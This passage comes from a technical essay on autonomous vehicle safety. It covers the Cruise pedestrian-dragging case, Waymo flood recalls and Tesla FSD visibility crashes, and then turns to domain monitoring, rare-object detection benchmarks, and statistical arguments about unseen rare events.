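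Cruise repeated that estimate in a public statement and said it applied to the software before the update. The upper figure is ten times the lower, and the recall report does not describe the simulations in enough detail for an outsider to check either figure. According to the report, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other cases, as was Uber's replay of the Tempe crash.

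The recall covered only what a taxi did after a collision. On 16 October, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. It was responding to two crashes and two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. The agency later analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision and three an injury. In all five collisions, the vehicle had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It did not say whether the vehicles had been cautious enough, so Koopman's criticism of the taxi's acceleration towards the crosswalk remains unanswered.

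More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators on 3 October, but nobody mentioned it in those briefings. Staff instead played or tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections interrupted the playback. Staff also kept telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop after hitting her. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that the company had failed to disclose that the taxi had moved again after stopping. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. However, it interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but none of the regulators.

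### Classifying the impact and the dragging

The taxi was probably inside its declared domain throughout. The DMV had authorised Cruise to operate without a safety driver, and the state's utilities commission had authorised it to charge for rides. The accounts of the crash do not establish whether the taxi met every limit those permits set on streets, hours, speed and weather, but they give no sign of a breach. The taxi was on a city street with a 25 mph limit and never exceeded 19.1 mph. Neither Cruise's recall report nor NHTSA's summary mentions an unmet condition. The complaints that Quinn Emanuel lists from the DMV's suspension order concern what Cruise disclosed, not where or when the taxi drove.

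After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had asked the company to scale back its operations. That request limited how much Cruise drove but did not change the conditions in which a taxi could operate. The faulty map does not put the taxi outside its operating domain either, because the map was part of the driving system, as in Waymo's utility pole case.

The first impact is harder to classify. Pedestrians often cross against the signal and get stuck between lanes, and any competent driver expects this. Few drivers would expect the next car to hit such a pedestrian and throw her into their lane. Cruise employees called the idea of tracking her through that sequence "unrealistic", and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in their discussions. They had an interest in defending the design, but nothing in the published evidence suggests that its designers had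 planned for such an event.

The throw left less than a second between her landing in the lane and the impact. Because this affected what the taxi had to do, the throw belongs in the description of the event, which makes the first impact an in-domain novelty. That does not excuse the taxi's earlier driving, because a pedestrian stranded in the next lane with a car approaching was a known hazard, and the software responded by moving slightly to the right while continuing to accelerate.

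The dragging was a known kind of case that Cruise's software failed to handle. Any competent driver who has hit a pedestrian knows that the person may be under the car. Cruise had foreseen this kind of collision too, since its software had an emergency stop for frontal impacts and treated unidentified objects as people. A system for responding to collisions with pedestrians has to work when the person is low, close and hidden from sensors on the roof, because someone a car has just run over usually is. This holds even if Cruise had not foreseen, as it could argue, a pedestrian lying so low and so close that the lidar could barely detect her.

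## Recognising that the vehicle has left its domain

A developer can rule out certain roads before a trip begins, as Waymo did when it narrowed its freeway scope. But weather, water and visibility can move outside the domain's limits during a trip, so the vehicle, its driver or the developer's staff must notice the change in time.

### Checking a list of conditions

A domain can be written as a list of conditions. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the actual values of things such as position, speed and water depth, and *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the ranges the developer allows, the vehicle is inside its domain only while

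***x*₁ is in *L*₁, and *x*₂ is in *L*₂, and so on up to *x*ₙ in *L*ₙ**

The software cannot check the actual values, so it checks an estimate of each. Suppose the town shuttle is allowed to drive through water up to 10 centimetres deep. If the water is 40 centimetres deep and the software estimates 5, the check passes and the shuttle drives in. The same perception error puts the shuttle in danger and prevents the software from detecting that it has left its domain.

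| Condition | Who or what checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted roads | Software compares the vehicle's position with a map | The map is out of date, or the position is wrong |
| Road type, in some Level 2 cars | The driver | The driver does not know the limit or ignores it |
| Speed | Wheel sensors, with speed limits from the map | The map has an old speed limit |
| Storms | Operations staff and software, using forecasts, alerts and live data | Flooding starts before the alert |
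| Water on the road | Cameras and lidar | Water looks like wet asphalt, or its depth is unclear |
| Glare, fog and dust | Software that rates the camera's images | It takes a washed-out image for an empty road |

Position is the easiest of these limits to enforce. Uber's test software would start only on a mapped route, whereas Tesla's Autopilot had no limit on road type, although the car had some of the data needed to set one. But even position can be harder to estimate in bad conditions. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) used *FRED*, a collection of recordings from flooded roads near Brisbane, Australia, to test eight methods of recognising a place from camera images. All eight were right every time on dry roads. On the same roads in flood, their average accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points. A vehicle that also uses lidar and satellite positioning would depend less on such methods.

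A check also needs an "unknown" result for when it cannot determine whether a condition holds. If a camera detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be clear or the camera may be blinded. If the software records both as "no vehicle", the automated vehicle will keep driving in either case. A cautious design treats an unknown condition as no longer met. The vehicle must then limit what it does or move to a minimal risk condition, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025).

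However, a more cautious vehicle makes more needless stops. Suppose a taxi checks 20 conditions once a minute, and each check wrongly fails once in 10,000 times. The taxi will stop needlessly about once every eight hours, and a fleet of 3,000 will do so about 360 times an hour.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, states that the taxi detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

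Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the recall notice, on higher-speed roads the systems tend to slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable.

The taxi had therefore detected the water, so the remaining error was in judging how dangerous it was or in deciding what to do. The recall report doesn't show which, because its field for the cause is blank. The trade-off between misses and false alarms may explain the error. Stopping for a harmless puddle is riskier on a 40 mph road than on a side street, so Waymo may have required stronger evidence before stopping on faster roads. That would explain why the defect was limited to those roads.

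Slowing down was a reasonable first response because it gave the software more time to examine the water. A car at 15 mph can stop in about 4 metres with hard braking, so a taxi that had slowed to that speed could have waited at the water's edge. Continuing made sense only if the software had good evidence that the water was shallow, and depth is hard to measure.

### Seeing water and estimating its depth

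A car at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop comfortably. The beam from a lidar sensor 2 metres above the road meets water 50 metres ahead at an angle of just over 2 degrees, and smooth water reflects most of that light onwards instead of back to the sensor. Malone and colleagues note that lidar often gets no reliable return from most of a flooded surface. The missing points may suggest water, but they do not show how deep it is.

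Cameras do not yet detect floodwater reliably. Malone and colleagues tested software that marks which parts of an image show water, and scored it from 0 to 100 by how well the marked area overlapped the real one. A network they trained at one site scored 86.88 there but between 6.93 and 31.06 at the other four. None of the other published models they tried scored above 43.42 at any site. The models had particular trouble with distant water, and some marked shadows or uneven surfaces as water. These were research models, so the scores do not measure Waymo's software, but they show how poorly training at one flood can carry over to another.

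A model that finds the water must still estimate its depth. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) reports that some methods look for the waterline on people or vehicles. These methods don't help on an empty road. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV that cars generally lack equipment to measure the depth of a puddle precisely (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026).

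A detailed map could help the vehicle estimate the depth of standing water. If the water's edge lies where the mapped road is 60 centimetres above its lowest point, the water is about 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. This method would not reveal a current or a washed-out section of road, so stopping would still be safer when the software was unsure.

### Limits based on weather and maps

As an interim remedy, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which a taxi was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 11 May it was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

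The interim limits failed in Atlanta a month after Waymo introduced them. On 20 May several taxis got into difficulty in a flash flood, and one needed recovery. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the flooding began before the weather service issued an alert. Alerts were only one of the company's sources of weather data, so the others also failed to keep the taxis away in time.

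One passenger, a videographer at the newspaper, got stuck three times on the same trip. Her taxi first pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at what she described as normal speed. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

The car park shows a weakness in the usual fallback of pulling over. In a flood, the vehicle must find somewhere dry to stop, so it still needs to perceive water correctly after it has recognised the danger. The second incident may also have been a different failure from the one in San Antonio. If the passenger was right about the speed, the software probably detected the water late or badly underestimated it, but no sensor data is public.

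A weather limit also does not cover floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its taxis would respond to one and got no answer on that point. Waymo paused service in Atlanta and, within days, in five other southern cities. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company also paused service in San Francisco on 18 November, after several taxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. If those taxis stopped before reaching deep water, they avoided the mistake made in San Antonio, but they still blocked the road.

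### Whether the floods were outside Waymo's domain

The public evidence does not show that Waymo had excluded flooded roads in San Antonio beforehand. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) claims that Level 3 to Level 5 systems typically exclude them, but it cites only SAE International's general taxonomy, which does not record what each developer has declared. Waymo's phrase "additional operating conditions" suggests that some weather limits already existed but does not specify them.

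The limits Waymo added after the San Antonio incident do not count as part of the vehicle's domain at the time. On the available evidence, the system handled a known hazard badly, and Waymo redrew the boundary in response. Competent drivers expect roads to flood in a heavy storm, and the software could already identify water that might be impassable. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio that day. The incident was the second flood-related one involving the city's Waymo taxis within a month, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*.

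If an unpublished rule did exclude such water, the taxi left its domain, partly recognised that it had, and failed to act. That would be a worse monitoring failure than missing the water altogether, because the information was already in the system.

Whether the Atlanta taxis had left their domain depends on how Waymo worded its new limits. If the limits excluded driving only when forecasts or alerts showed a high risk, the taxis may have been inside their domain while standing in floodwater, but if the limits excluded flooded roads, they were outside it. Staff can check a rule about alerts more easily, but a rule about water describes the danger directly. Waymo already knew about the hazard, because it had recalled its fleet over it three weeks earlier.

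### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, works on city streets as well as highways and relies only on cameras to detect the road and other traffic. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By the time the agency closed it on 18 March 2026, the number of reported crashes had risen to nine. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

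In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes further crashes that came to light in Tesla's responses. In each of these, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is of little use to a Level 2 driver. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 160 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in about five seconds at that speed. If the camera's range is only 60 metres, the same driver can stop in time only at about 35 mph or less. The software therefore has to detect that its range has shrunk before any obstacle comes into view. It could do this by checking how far ahead it can still detect lane markings, for example.

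The driver cannot always make up for this. A driver can see fog but may not know that low sun has blinded a camera elsewhere on the car. Without radar, the car also lacks a separate check on what its cameras miss.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In April 2025 Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, the method would not restore everything the camera misses in fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

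NHTSA closed its first investigation, PE24031, and replaced it the same day with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the opening summary, NHTSA writes that the available data raise concerns about the detection software "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when the update had gone out or which cars had it, and it was examining six more recent crashes that might be related.

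The nine crashes cannot show how often the software fails, because NHTSA chose cases where visibility was poor and something went wrong. When a warning worked, there would mostly be no crash to report. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described NHTSA's analysis as under way in October 2026. The analysis could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

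Whether these crashes were domain violations depends on the limits Tesla had declared for Full Self-Driving, which the agency's summaries do not include. The older Autopilot manual advised against use in bad weather with poor visibility. If a similar limit applied, crashes in thick fog were probably violations. Crashes in glare on a clear day are less certain, because a driver could reasonably think such a warning covered only bad weather. These conditions were already known, since every driver meets low sun and Tesla had built software specifically to detect when its cameras were blinded. If Tesla had declared no limit, the crashes were known cases that the system handled badly.

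### Tests of run-time domain monitors

A run-time domain monitor is software that checks the domain's conditions while the vehicle drives. Building a separate detector for every condition takes a lot of work, so some researchers have tried vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 232 conditions, including types of road marking, damaged surfaces and kinds of precipitation. They collected ten images of each condition and measured how often a model named it.

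The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 73% of them, and GPT-4o identified 72%. GPT-4o's result depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. It identified only 40% when given a plain list of conditions, and 22% when it had to name the type of road first, because an early mistake restricted its later answers.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is not enough for a monitor working alone in a vehicle, since a missed violation could let the system run in unsafe conditions. They think the models are more useful for checking routes beforehand, with people reviewing the results. The images were mostly clear daytime ones, so a monitor might do worse at night or in conditions that blind a camera. Newer models may do better. Checking successive images would help less than the miss rate suggests, because a model is likely to make the same mistake on three images of the same fog. If its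 errors were independent, a model that misses 27% of conditions would miss the same one in three successive images only 2% of the time.

The researchers also measured false alarms on a simpler set of street images. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o for this task because a false report could make a vehicle stop needlessly in dense traffic.

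A perfect domain monitor would still miss some dangerous situations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies software for landing aircraft by camera, points out that the limits declared for a whole system do not always match those of the data its networks were trained on. For example, the mirror that fooled the town shuttle violated no declared condition, but the training images may have contained nothing like it.

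Another approach is to check what the vehicle does. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a vision-language model to predict what action a scene requires, without showing it the outcome, and then compares the prediction with how the vehicle moved. In San Antonio, such a monitor might have predicted a stop and flagged a taxi that only slowed down. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77% of inappropriate actions and passed 88% of appropriate ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step caught 54% and passed 93%.

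The false alarms would be a serious problem on real roads, where inappropriate actions are much rarer than in the test. If one clip in 1,000 showed such an action, a monitor with these scores would raise about 155 false alarms for each inappropriate action it caught. That is far too many to let the monitor stop a taxi by itself, though engineers could use it to choose which recorded drives to review.

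## How detectors handle rare objects, and how many kinds stay unseen

A domain monitor cannot flag an unfamiliar object on a permitted road in good weather, so avoiding it depends on the vehicle's detector. Researchers have measured how often detectors miss unusual objects that someone has already photographed. Estimating how many kinds of object nobody has recorded yet requires statistical methods.

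### Objects that belong to no class

Developers train most detectors on a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist. How a network handles an object outside that list, such as a sofa in the road, depends on the type of network. An object detector draws boxes around things on its list and treats the rest as background. If a sofa appears in a training image without a label, training penalises the network for drawing a box around it, so the network learns to ignore sofas.

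A segmentation network instead assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every lidar point, so it must give the sofa whichever known class fits best. *DriveOSS* (2026), a test for unknown objects in lidar data, illustrates this. The vehicle will at least avoid the sofa if the network labels it "car", but may drive into it if the label is "road".

An anomaly score is meant to flag such objects. A segmentation network calculates a number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score for a pixel is

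**anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability**

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses this formula as the first step of a more elaborate detector. A pixel that is 98% likely to be road scores 0.02. One that is 40% likely to be a car, 35% road and 25% pedestrian scores 0.6, and the software flags it if the threshold is below 0.6.

Networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen, as Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Part of the reason is softmax, which turns the network's class scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. If road scores 6, car 2 and pedestrian 1, the probability of road is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or about 98%. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 give the same probability, although every class fits much worse.

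Researchers have tried other scores for detecting unfamiliar objects. Some run several versions of a network and measure how much their predictions disagree. Others rebuild the image from the network's class labels and look for places where the copy differs from the original, since no label describes an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. Training the network to assign equal probability to every class when shown pictures of unrelated objects also helps.

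### The CODA corner cases

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,500 real driving scenes from Germany, Singapore and China. An object qualified if it blocked the car's path or was about to, and was either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one. The scenes contain 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, and more than 90% of the objects are outside the usual classes.

Many of the objects counted as novel are not rare on the road. Most are traffic cones and barriers, which have that label only because the usual class lists omit them. They were new to the training data but would not surprise a designer or driver.

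Most of the scenes came from a set of one million. Software grouped nearby lidar points into objects, then discarded any that a neural network labelled as background in the camera images or that a detector already recognised. People checked the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept 1,057.

Li and colleagues measured average recall, the share of objects for which a detector draws an accurate enough box, averaged over looser and stricter accuracy thresholds. The best detector found 12.8% of the objects, compared with 40.4% on ordinary images from the dataset used to train it. Accepting rougher boxes raised its score only to 23.2%. Recall for unusual examples of common classes, such as cars and cyclists, was on average more than 21 percentage points below the detectors' results on ordinary images. A detector built to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown" scored 8.3%.

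These results are four years old and come from research detectors that processed one camera image at a time. The selection method also lowered the scores by removing many objects that a detector could already find.

Lidar offers a partial solution, since software can group its points into objects without identifying them. Li and colleagues tested their selection software as a detector on a part of CODA that it had not helped to choose. It found 44.9% of the large objects, while a standard camera detector found 8.3% by the same measure. A vehicle with lidar can therefore detect many objects that its camera network would miss. Its software must still assess how dangerous they are, and Waymo's apparently failed to do this correctly with the utility pole.

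### Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues built two tests for segmentation networks. The anomaly test has 100 images from the web with 26 types of object, such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles, that fit none of the 19 classes in a widely used street-scene dataset. The obstacle test has 327 images of roads with 31 types of object lying on them, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The organisers keep the correct answers private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the tests.

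One measure is pixel-level average precision. The other is the share of normal pixels that the method wrongly flags when the organisers set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels.

| | Anomaly track: precision | Anomaly track: normal pixels flagged | Obstacle track: precision | Obstacle track: normal pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple softmax score, 2021 | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
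| Best method, 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| Best results listed in July 2026 | 96.59 | 1.98% | 95.29 | 0.05% |

The last row combines results from four methods in a comparison by Mu and colleagues. Their own method has the highest precision on the anomaly track.

Pixel scores have improved greatly since 2021, but they give most weight to large objects. The best method of 2021 scored 85.1 on the obstacle track but missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even under a lenient definition of detection, and reported 151 obstacles that did not exist. The 2026 figures are all pixel scores, so they do not show how many obstacles the newer methods miss.

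A false alarm rate of 0.05% also does not determine how many false obstacles a detector reports. If the road fills 40% of a two-megapixel image, 0.05% of the road is about 400 pixels. The benchmark's standard procedure discards groups smaller than 50 pixels on this track, so those 400 pixels could form anywhere from zero to eight false obstacles.

Performance also varies a lot between tests. A method called PixOOD achieved a precision of 93.55 on a separate test of small items left on the road, but 68.88 on the anomaly track, where it flagged 54% of normal pixels. Mu and colleagues' method did better on the anomaly track (96.59) than on the small items (77.81). A developer would need to know which test's objects resemble those its own vehicles will meet.

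Many methods look for unfamiliar textures and can miss a familiar object in a hazardous place, such as a traffic cone in the lane instead of on the verge. To teach a network to spot such objects, Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects from street scenes on to the road.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models

An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects described in words, so a developer can use it to look for wheelchairs without first labelling thousands of them. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a detector with lidar and reports large gains on classes that seldom appear in driving data, such as construction workers.

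According to *Semantic-Drive* (2025), though, these detectors often mislabel wheelchairs as pedestrians or cyclists. This matters when the software uses an object's class to predict its movement, as Uber's did in Tempe. Developers also have to supply the list of object names, which can include "sofa" and "ladder" but not an object they did not foresee.

Vision-language models can describe a scene without a predefined list of object types. *Semantic-Drive* used them to search recorded drives, and they found a large dumpster blocking the road, a type of static object that ordinary tracking software often filters out. The example is encouraging, but it comes from a search of recordings and does not show how often the method would miss a dumpster.

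Such models may also rely less on the picture than their answers suggest. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open-source models yes-or-no questions about weather and junctions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The best model answered 78% of the weather questions correctly, where guessing would get about half right. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image, the models still gave confident driving decisions. Their accuracy on questions containing a negation was close to chance.

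Some models also favoured one answer. One was right on 86% of questions whose correct answer was "no" but only 44% of those whose correct answer was "yes". Larger models might do better, and the test did not involve rare objects. But a model that relies on what is usually on roads is least useful when something rare is there.

### Driving tests built from rare scenes

Other tests go beyond detection and judge what a driving system would do in a rare scene. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published 4,021 segments of camera video from Waymo's driving logs, sorted into 11 groups such as construction, cyclists, special vehicles and debris.

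Software searched the logs of 6.39 million miles of driving for such scenes and selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, which is 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover about 600 such miles a week.

The test asks a model for its path over the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model that stays close to one of them gets that path's score. If *s* is the path's score and *r* is the model's deviation divided by the permitted deviation, then outside the permitted zone

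**score = *s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)**

At speeds above 11 metres per second (25 mph), a model may deviate by up to 1.8 metres sideways or 7.2 metres along the road after five seconds. A model that ends up 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 8 has deviated by 1.2 times the limit (*r* = 1.2), so it scores about 5. The final score is the average of the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

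The best method that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.99. That score is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because even a model that turns right when every rated path turns left receives the minimum score of 4. A model that scored 8.4 in nine scenes out of ten and went completely the wrong way in the tenth would average almost 8.

The cars in the recordings also cannot react to the model's path. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this by letting the model drive in a simulator. It pairs routes, 200 in all, to compare a model's driving in familiar situations with its driving in 17 new types of situation. The seven models tested often relied on shortcuts learned in training and lacked a fallback for situations they could not handle.

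A later model, *BLUE* (2026), successfully completed 59% of the unfamiliar routes, up from 55% for the model it was based on. A program with direct access to the simulator's data about every object completed 95%, so nearly all the routes were drivable. The gap between *BLUE* and this program may reflect perception, planning or both.

### Rare scenes and difficult scenes

Common scenes also cause errors. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) compared rarity with difficulty for a model that navigates city streets from video. Only 24% of the episodes in which the model did worst were rare, and 14% of the rare episodes were among its worst. Rare episodes were still about three times as likely as the average episode to be difficult. The model did not drive a car, so the percentages may not carry over, but many robotaxi failures also happen in common situations. Tech Brew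 (2026) points out that stopped school buses are too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle.

### What these tests leave out

A detector's score covers only one stage of perception. Uber's car detected the woman in Tempe more than five seconds before the impact, and Waymo's taxi in Atlanta recognised the school bus, so both might have passed a detection test. A vehicle can also do better than its detector's score suggests. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) points out that an unfamiliar object in one frame will probably be in the next frame too, which gives the software several chances to notice it. Lidar and radar may also help.

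The detection tests may count false alarms, but they do not measure the consequences each one would have on the road. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for real roads, partly because it has far too few images to represent every type of anomaly.

The number of objects also limits what the results can show. A method that found all 388 obstacles on the obstacle track could still miss as many as 0.8% of similar obstacles, because a method with that miss rate would find all 388 about one time in 20. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data for such systems, told Tech Brew that traditional carmakers have learned to expect something closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. If that meant finding 99.997% of obstacles, a developer would have to test about 100,000 obstacles without a miss to demonstrate it.

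### No failures in *n* trials

These figures come from a rule for interpreting a clean record. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large *n*,

***p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

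This is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the record is not enough to prove it.

Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate would have been 3 ÷ 50,000, or one in about 17,000 trips. At 11.2 miles a trip, that limit is one serious collision every 187,000 miles. American drivers have about one fatal crash in 92 million miles, so Uber's record on the route could not have shown that the car was close to as safe as a human driver.

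*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to whole fleets, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse than human drivers. The rule gives the same answer, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

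Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that a vehicle is safe enough.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepts the calculation but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair point about cars already on sale, such as Tesla's, but those are Level 2 cars whose drivers correct many of the system's mistakes, so their record does not show how the system would perform alone. Data from cars already sold also comes too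 late for a developer who wants the evidence before release.

### How long until a rare event happens again

A fleet's average wait for the next event, in weeks, is the average number of miles between events divided by the miles the fleet drives each week. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in late 2025. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls then rose by almost half in a year, so three million miles a week is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

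At that mileage, a fleet with the failure rate Cruise estimated would have such a collision every 3 to 33 weeks on average. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one within a year is about 79%. The estimate was for Cruise's software, so this is not a forecast for Waymo. Cruise's chief executive called the event extremely rare, but that is little reassurance once a fleet is large.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind

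So far the calculations treat all failures alike. A developer may also want to know how likely it is that the next odd event will be of a kind its vehicles have never met. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, gives an answer from a list of past events:

**chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events**

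Suppose the town shuttle's log contains 20 odd events.

| Kind of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Plastic bag in the lane | 9 |
| Loose dog | 5 |
| Fallen branch | 3 |
| Ladder on the road | 1 |
| Sofa on the road | 1 |
| Mirror carried across the street | 1 |

Three kinds appear once, so the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 3 ÷ 20, or 15%.

Removing each event from the log in turn shows why this works. For 17 of the 20 events, the other 19 include one of the same kind. Only the ladder, the sofa and the mirror, 15% of the events, have no match in the rest of the log. The next event should therefore have about a 15% chance of being a new kind.

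Twenty events are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides events into kinds. If the log separated dogs by breed, more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise. As with the test for foresight, a sensible division separates events by differences that affect what the vehicle has to do.

The estimate gives the probability of encountering a new kind of event, not the number of kinds still unseen. A 15% chance could come from three unseen kinds that each account for 5% of events, or from 15,000 that each account for 0.001%. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, since a new kind of litter counts as much as a new kind of collision.

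### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) centers an argument on the difference between a few unseen kinds of surprise and thousands. He imagines two worlds that differ only in how many kinds of surprise exist. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate to his figures.

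| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the developer fixes every kind seen | Very long, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |
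| Good–Turing estimate after testing | Close to 0 | About 99% |

If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, the developer can drive, find failures and fix them until hardly any remain, but if there are 100,000, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make the vehicle only 1% safer. Koopman calls the second distribution heavy-tailed because very rare kinds account for most of the surprises. His 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* suggests that developers work out general classes of unusual situation from what they have recorded, since driving and fixing alone may not be enough.

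Koopman does not claim to know whether the tail is heavy, and the slide on heavy tails has a question mark in its title. The evidence is thin. In CODA, a few classes account for most objects and some have only a handful of examples, which fits a heavy tail, but 34 classes are too few to be conclusive. Developers could learn more by calculating the Good–Turing estimate from their own logs. If the estimate fell quickly as mileage grew, the approach of driving and fixing the failures found would be working.

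### Large fleets, simulation and models that generalise

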